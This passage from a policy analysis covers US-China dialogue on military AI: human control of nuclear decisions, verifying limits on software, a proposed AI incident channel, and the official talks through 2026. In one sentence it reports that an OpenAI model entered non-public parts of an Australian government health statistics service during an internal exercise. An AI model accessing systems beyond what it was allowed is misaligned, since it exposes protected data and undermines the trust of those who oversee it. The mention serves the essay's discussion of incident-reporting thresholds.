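Zhu's argument about stability is stronger. Nobody on the ground can tell whether an approaching B-2 carries nuclear or conventional bombs, and if AI helps the bomber find mobile launchers, either kind of bomb threatens a country's second-strike capability. The problem has grown since 2021, because the United States has certified one version of the F-35 to carry a nuclear bomb. A rule for all nuclear-capable platforms would also restrict China, whose DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, but Zhu asked only the United States to close the loophole.

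### Other nuclear powers and other weapons

Sun wants China and the United States to encourage Britain, France and Russia, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, to adopt the principle, and to promote joint statements on it at the United Nations. Britain and France should be easy to persuade, because in 2022 they and the United States promised, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. A statement by all five members modelled on the Biden-Xi wording would therefore commit those three countries to less than they have already promised, and its value would lie in committing Russia. Analysts believe that Russia still has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for sending launch orders if an attack kills the country's leaders.

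Wider international agreement has been difficult. The United States included a nuclear pledge in the first version of its declaration on responsible military AI, in February 2023, but removed it from the version other states endorsed that November. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it. In an essay published in June 2026, Sun still treats the other nuclear powers' agreement to a shared principle as a goal.

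Sun would also extend human control to other strategic systems "with high deterrence potential". He leaves their definition to further discussion, which he thinks could begin in Track II talks. Anti-satellite weapons are a plausible candidate, because an attack on a warning satellite could look like the start of a nuclear war, and there is usually time for a person to decide whether to carry it out. Missile defences are a poor candidate, because they may have only seconds to fire, and requiring a human decision for every shot could make them useless.

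### The commitment under Trump

CNAS reported in May 2026 that no further talks had followed the brief mention of AI at Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea the previous October. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI at their Beijing summit that month, but does not mention nuclear weapons. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages on AI from the two governments' accounts of their September summit in Washington, and those passages do not mention nuclear weapons either.

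Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's description implicitly covers nuclear strikes, and it also covers large conventional operations, which the 2024 rule on nuclear use did not. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who passes on a machine's order without being able to question it is still involved.

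The Chinese account of the same meeting does not mention this agreement. Xinhua reported Xi as saying, without referring to weapons, that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence appears among Xi's own remarks, not among the points both sides agreed on. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

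Beijing does not appear to have abandoned the 2024 commitment, since state television was still citing it in October 2026. None of these accounts suggests that Washington has renounced it, though the closest the Trump administration comes to reaffirming it in these accounts is Bessent's statement. The two presidents are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could restore the explicit reference to nuclear weapons.

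## Objections, rival approaches and what governments have done

Members of the dialogue disagree about which military uses of AI to tackle first and whether anyone could verify compliance with a limit on software. Outsiders can reasonably question whether CISS's proposals help predict what China will do.

### What to govern first

Sisson thinks the two governments need a shared method for choosing what to work on. In the exchange with Xiao that Brookings published, Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases: something sets it off, a military platform acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. If the response also relies on AI, that system may fail too and make the crisis worse.

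A crisis can begin with a technical failure, such as an error in the model or a signal distorted by natural interference. It can also begin when one government disrupts or destroys another's systems, whether deliberately, by accident or without authorisation. Sisson offers three ways to rank these triggers and the responses to them:

- by risk, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of the harm;
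- by volume, meaning the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis;
- by maturity, meaning how soon militaries could put the system into service.

Governments could combine these methods, or give top priority to whatever would hurt civilians most. Sisson doesn't recommend one, because she sees no reason to expect any to work better than the others.

Ranking systems by risk is difficult, as an invented example shows. Suppose surveillance software has a 10% chance each year of mistaking a fishing boat for a warship and starting a clash that kills 1,000 people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that a failure in nuclear warning software would kill ten million. If the annual chance of that failure is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year and the warning software should come first. If the chance is one in a million,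 the expected toll is ten and the surveillance software should come first. Nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth. Sun, who also replied to Sisson, would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the rest, in case an immature technology advances suddenly.

Xiao praised Sisson's method but saw a bigger obstacle in the security dilemma, a term from the American political scientist John Herz. When states arm to protect themselves, others feel less safe and arm in turn. If China builds drone swarms to defend its coast, American commanders see a threat to their ships, and the United States builds weapons to destroy the swarms. China then decides it needs more drones, and both countries spend more and feel less secure, though neither wanted a fight.

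Xiao finds each of Herz's conditions in the AI competition. No international authority governs the technology, the two countries suspect each other's intentions, and each takes protective steps that the other considers hostile. Beijing, for example, sees American export controls as an attempt to contain China. She concludes that confidence-building measures require efforts to escape the security dilemma, and that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward".

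Ranking systems by maturity would require each military to reveal what it is about to deploy. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it down will treat questions about its upcoming systems as espionage. Xiao would therefore begin with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices, and have both sides mark out "red lines" around subjects too sensitive for cooperation. Sun, another member of the Chinese team, uses the same phrase differently, to mean military uses of AI that both countries would forbid.

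Xiao's best example weakens the case for building trust first. She calls the 2024 understanding on nuclear decisions a valuable precedent, but Biden and Xi reached it while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Xiao doesn't ask Sisson to wait for trust, though, since she calls a shared hierarchy of risks "a constructive starting point". She and Sisson disagree mostly about how much a ranking of risks can achieve while Washington and Beijing distrust each other so much.

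Qi raises a more serious problem in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. He doubts that the competition is simply a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour, not just to preserve it. In a pure security dilemma, a government that was certain its rival would hold back would do the same, because it only wants to be safe. If Qi is right, it might build the weapon anyway to gain an advantage. Trust alone would not prevent this, so the two countries would also need some way to detect and penalise cheating.

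### Whether anyone could check a limit on software

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software a drone is running. Kahl, replying to Sisson, said that software with military uses, such as tools for cyberattacks, is likely to sit on civilian networks as well as military ones, and that even within the armed forces, a drone or satellite with AI looks much like one without it. Inspectors could ask to see the code, but the code might show a rival how to defeat the system, and the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left.

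Human control is at least as hard to check, because it depends on what officers do. To confirm that a person had approved every target, inspectors would need records that a military could forge or refuse to hand over. Sun accepts that states must be able to show that control is genuine. He writes that people's role in many systems supposedly under human control is "often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight". He proposes that militaries log errors and report regularly on cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what people expected. Such records would help a military supervise itself, but Sun does not explain why a military would show them to a rival.

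The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent because its members gave up a whole class of weapons without agreeing on inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme. Defenders of limits can answer that most countries had no such programme, and that even when a rule can't be verified, engineers can use it to decide what to build and officers to decide what to refuse. That helps if a government intends to comply, but it does little to reassure the government's rivals.

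Kahl therefore recommends "no-regrets" measures that would help even if verified limits prove impossible. The two militaries could announce exercises involving drone swarms, compare testing procedures without sharing code, and agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended. He still supports some limits, and suggests that a person should have to authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one side's fighter jets intercept the other's aircraft. Outsiders couldn't verify that promise either, but both sides would give up little by making it, because neither wants to shoot in such encounters.

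The most developed confidence-building measure from the Chinese team is Qi's proposal for an incident channel. Qi does not want officials to use it to resolve the whole crisis or to settle blame. They would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". In other words, they would ask whether anything has really happened, whether it is confined to one place, whether a system is merely working badly, whether someone has faked the signs, and whether other systems are at risk. He suggests that they quickly exchange:

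- the time window of the incident;
- the sector affected;
- how confident they are, so far, about who or what is responsible;
- any signs of spoofing;
- the steps taken to contain the spread.

Suppose twelve Chinese drones leave an exercise area at night and fly towards an American destroyer. Beijing reports that they stopped obeying commands at 2:05, that no other unit is affected, and that it suspects a faulty software update but has low confidence in this. It has found no sign of false commands and has grounded every drone with the same update. The destroyer's captain may still shoot the drones down, but Washington now has a reason not to treat them as the first wave of an attack.

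A government planning an attack could send the same message, so its value depends on details the other side can check. For instance, American radar might show whether the remaining drones had landed. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A forger could also imitate the channel, so Kahl wants agreed ways to verify text and voices on official lines.

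The Cold War hotline's record is modestly encouraging. Dong notes that leaders first used it formally during the Six-Day War of 1967, and again in wars in 1971 and 1973. On more than one occasion it gave leaders a few hours to think, though it settled none of the underlying disputes.

In September 2026, three months after CISS published Qi's essay, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. There is no public evidence that the essay led to the agreement, and the official plan lacks the details that Qi tried to supply. Neither government has publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own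 AI models. That description could exclude a malfunctioning weapon, or an incident that one side notices in the other's systems.

EconoTimes also reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, American officials might regard it as an embarrassing accident and Chinese officials as a state-sponsored intrusion. Without an agreed threshold for reporting incidents, Beijing might discover the intrusion before American officials had decided whether to report it.

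CISS has worked on similar measures with Europeans. It held four dialogues with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation, in 2024 and 2025. Their joint summary, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes two scenarios. In one, a decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship, and agencies in different countries have no standard way to sort out the mistake. The other concerns whether designers, operators or those who supervise the decisions are accountable when AI-enabled weapons cause unintended harm in a land war.

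Participants wanted to build confidence in phases, giving priority to technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems, and to misunderstandings that arise when countries take different technical approaches. They also wanted countries to tell each other promptly about incidents, vulnerabilities and major security risks. These steps are less specific than Qi's list, and the summary has no timetable.

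The organisers also call on militaries to "appropriately slow down" AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, to leave room for human judgment. This is a limit on use, so Kahl's verification problem applies to it. Militaries would also find it much easier to follow while shadowing a foreign ship than under missile attack.

### Whether the proposals reflect Chinese policy

CISS's proposals are not binding, and China's official statements on military AI impose few obligations either. In its 2021 position paper, China urged states, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently, keep it under human control and avoid seeking absolute military advantage. China has continued to argue for prudence and human control in international forums, including in its 2025 submission to the United Nations.

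CISS's language is very close to that of the government's position paper. Fu called for restraint a year before the paper, and Zhu did so a day after it. These dates are consistent with CISS having influenced officials, but also with it having drawn on the same internal discussions. Fu's proposals are more specific than the government's paper, which has no counterpart to her five levels of autonomy or her off-limits areas, so those details are the least safe to read as Chinese policy.

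The United States has gone further than China in giving orders to its own forces. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Qi argues that China's approach takes a "somewhat more explicitly regulatory form", but his examples are a position paper and a governance initiative addressed to all countries. China has published no comparable order to its own armed forces. But the American directive still permits autonomous weapons that pass review, the Pentagon can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and a future defence secretary could rewrite it.

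The US Political Declaration of 2023 is more like the Chinese papers. States that endorse it promise to use military AI in line with international law, with safeguards against unintended bias, accidents and escalation. It is not legally binding, and China has not endorsed it.

| Text | Who must obey it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| CISS's proposals, 2020–2026 | Nobody | Restraint, human control, a few prohibited uses |
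| China's 2021 paper and 2025 submission | Nobody; statements of policy | Prudence and human control |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Human judgment over force; senior review of certain weapons |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a political promise | Lawful use and safeguards against accidents |

Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, though 35 of the 85 countries attending did. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, while China had endorsed the 2023 call to action but not the 2024 document. China prefers to make rules at the United Nations, so its refusal does not prove that it objects to the principles. But the declaration was voluntary, and signing it would have restricted them little. Since both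 governments say they want responsible military AI, their refusal is at least weak evidence that they put a high value on their freedom to act.

China's military programmes are better evidence of its priorities. Qi writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. Qi adds that both countries already use AI widely in their weapons and support systems. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself. The unveiling does not show that the army has put the vehicle into service or lets it act alone.

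None of this clearly violates CISS's proposals, partly because they are too loose. China could pursue nearly all of its known programmes and still claim to follow them.

This strengthens the charge that CISS speaks for the state. Ministries commission research from the centre, its glossary group used the government's definition of an unacceptable weapon, and Zhu and Xiao direct most of their criticism at Washington. On this view, the dialogue gives Beijing a respectable way to press for limits on American weapons without offering to limit its own.

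The reply is that experts with no access to the government would be of little use in such talks. American participants want to learn what Beijing might accept and to get their own arguments to people who can act on them. In the China-Europe summary, CISS and its partner openly recommend inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers. The American side, led by a former Pentagon official, also has links to government.

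The Chinese team is close to government, but its members sometimes depart from official language. China says it does not seek an AI arms race, for example, yet Qi writes that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI and that both want changes to their own advantage. This is fairly candid for a Chinese scholar publishing through CISS. The team's closeness to government makes its proposals reasonable evidence of what Beijing is willing to discuss, but they are poor evidence of what the Chinese military does.

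### The official talks

The first intergovernmental meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sun says officials discussed the technology's risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern, but he doesn't mention weapons. He also says the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. That overstates the result, because two years later they had to agree to start again.

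They did so when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for an American audience, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it reveals, and it illustrates Kahl's point that transparency can look like espionage.

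The renewed talks began as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first AI dialogue under that mechanism took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's brief account doesn't mention military AI. Trade officials can discuss commercial models and export controls, but they have no authority over targeting software or rules for drones.

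At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, according to wording from both governments quoted by ChinaTechNews. The phrase is broad enough to include weapons but doesn't commit anyone to discussing them. Bessent expected the American side to bring up two topics at the next exchange, due in November: checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. The second could cover military decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic.

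Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, if Bessent's account of their understanding on human involvement is right. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the race for AI supremacy. If so, the two countries have again found some common ground before resolving their rivalry.

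It is less clear whether military AI has a place in the regular dialogue. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, and it is unclear whether it took place. Neither government has publicly listed military AI as a separate agenda item or announced that defence officials will take part.
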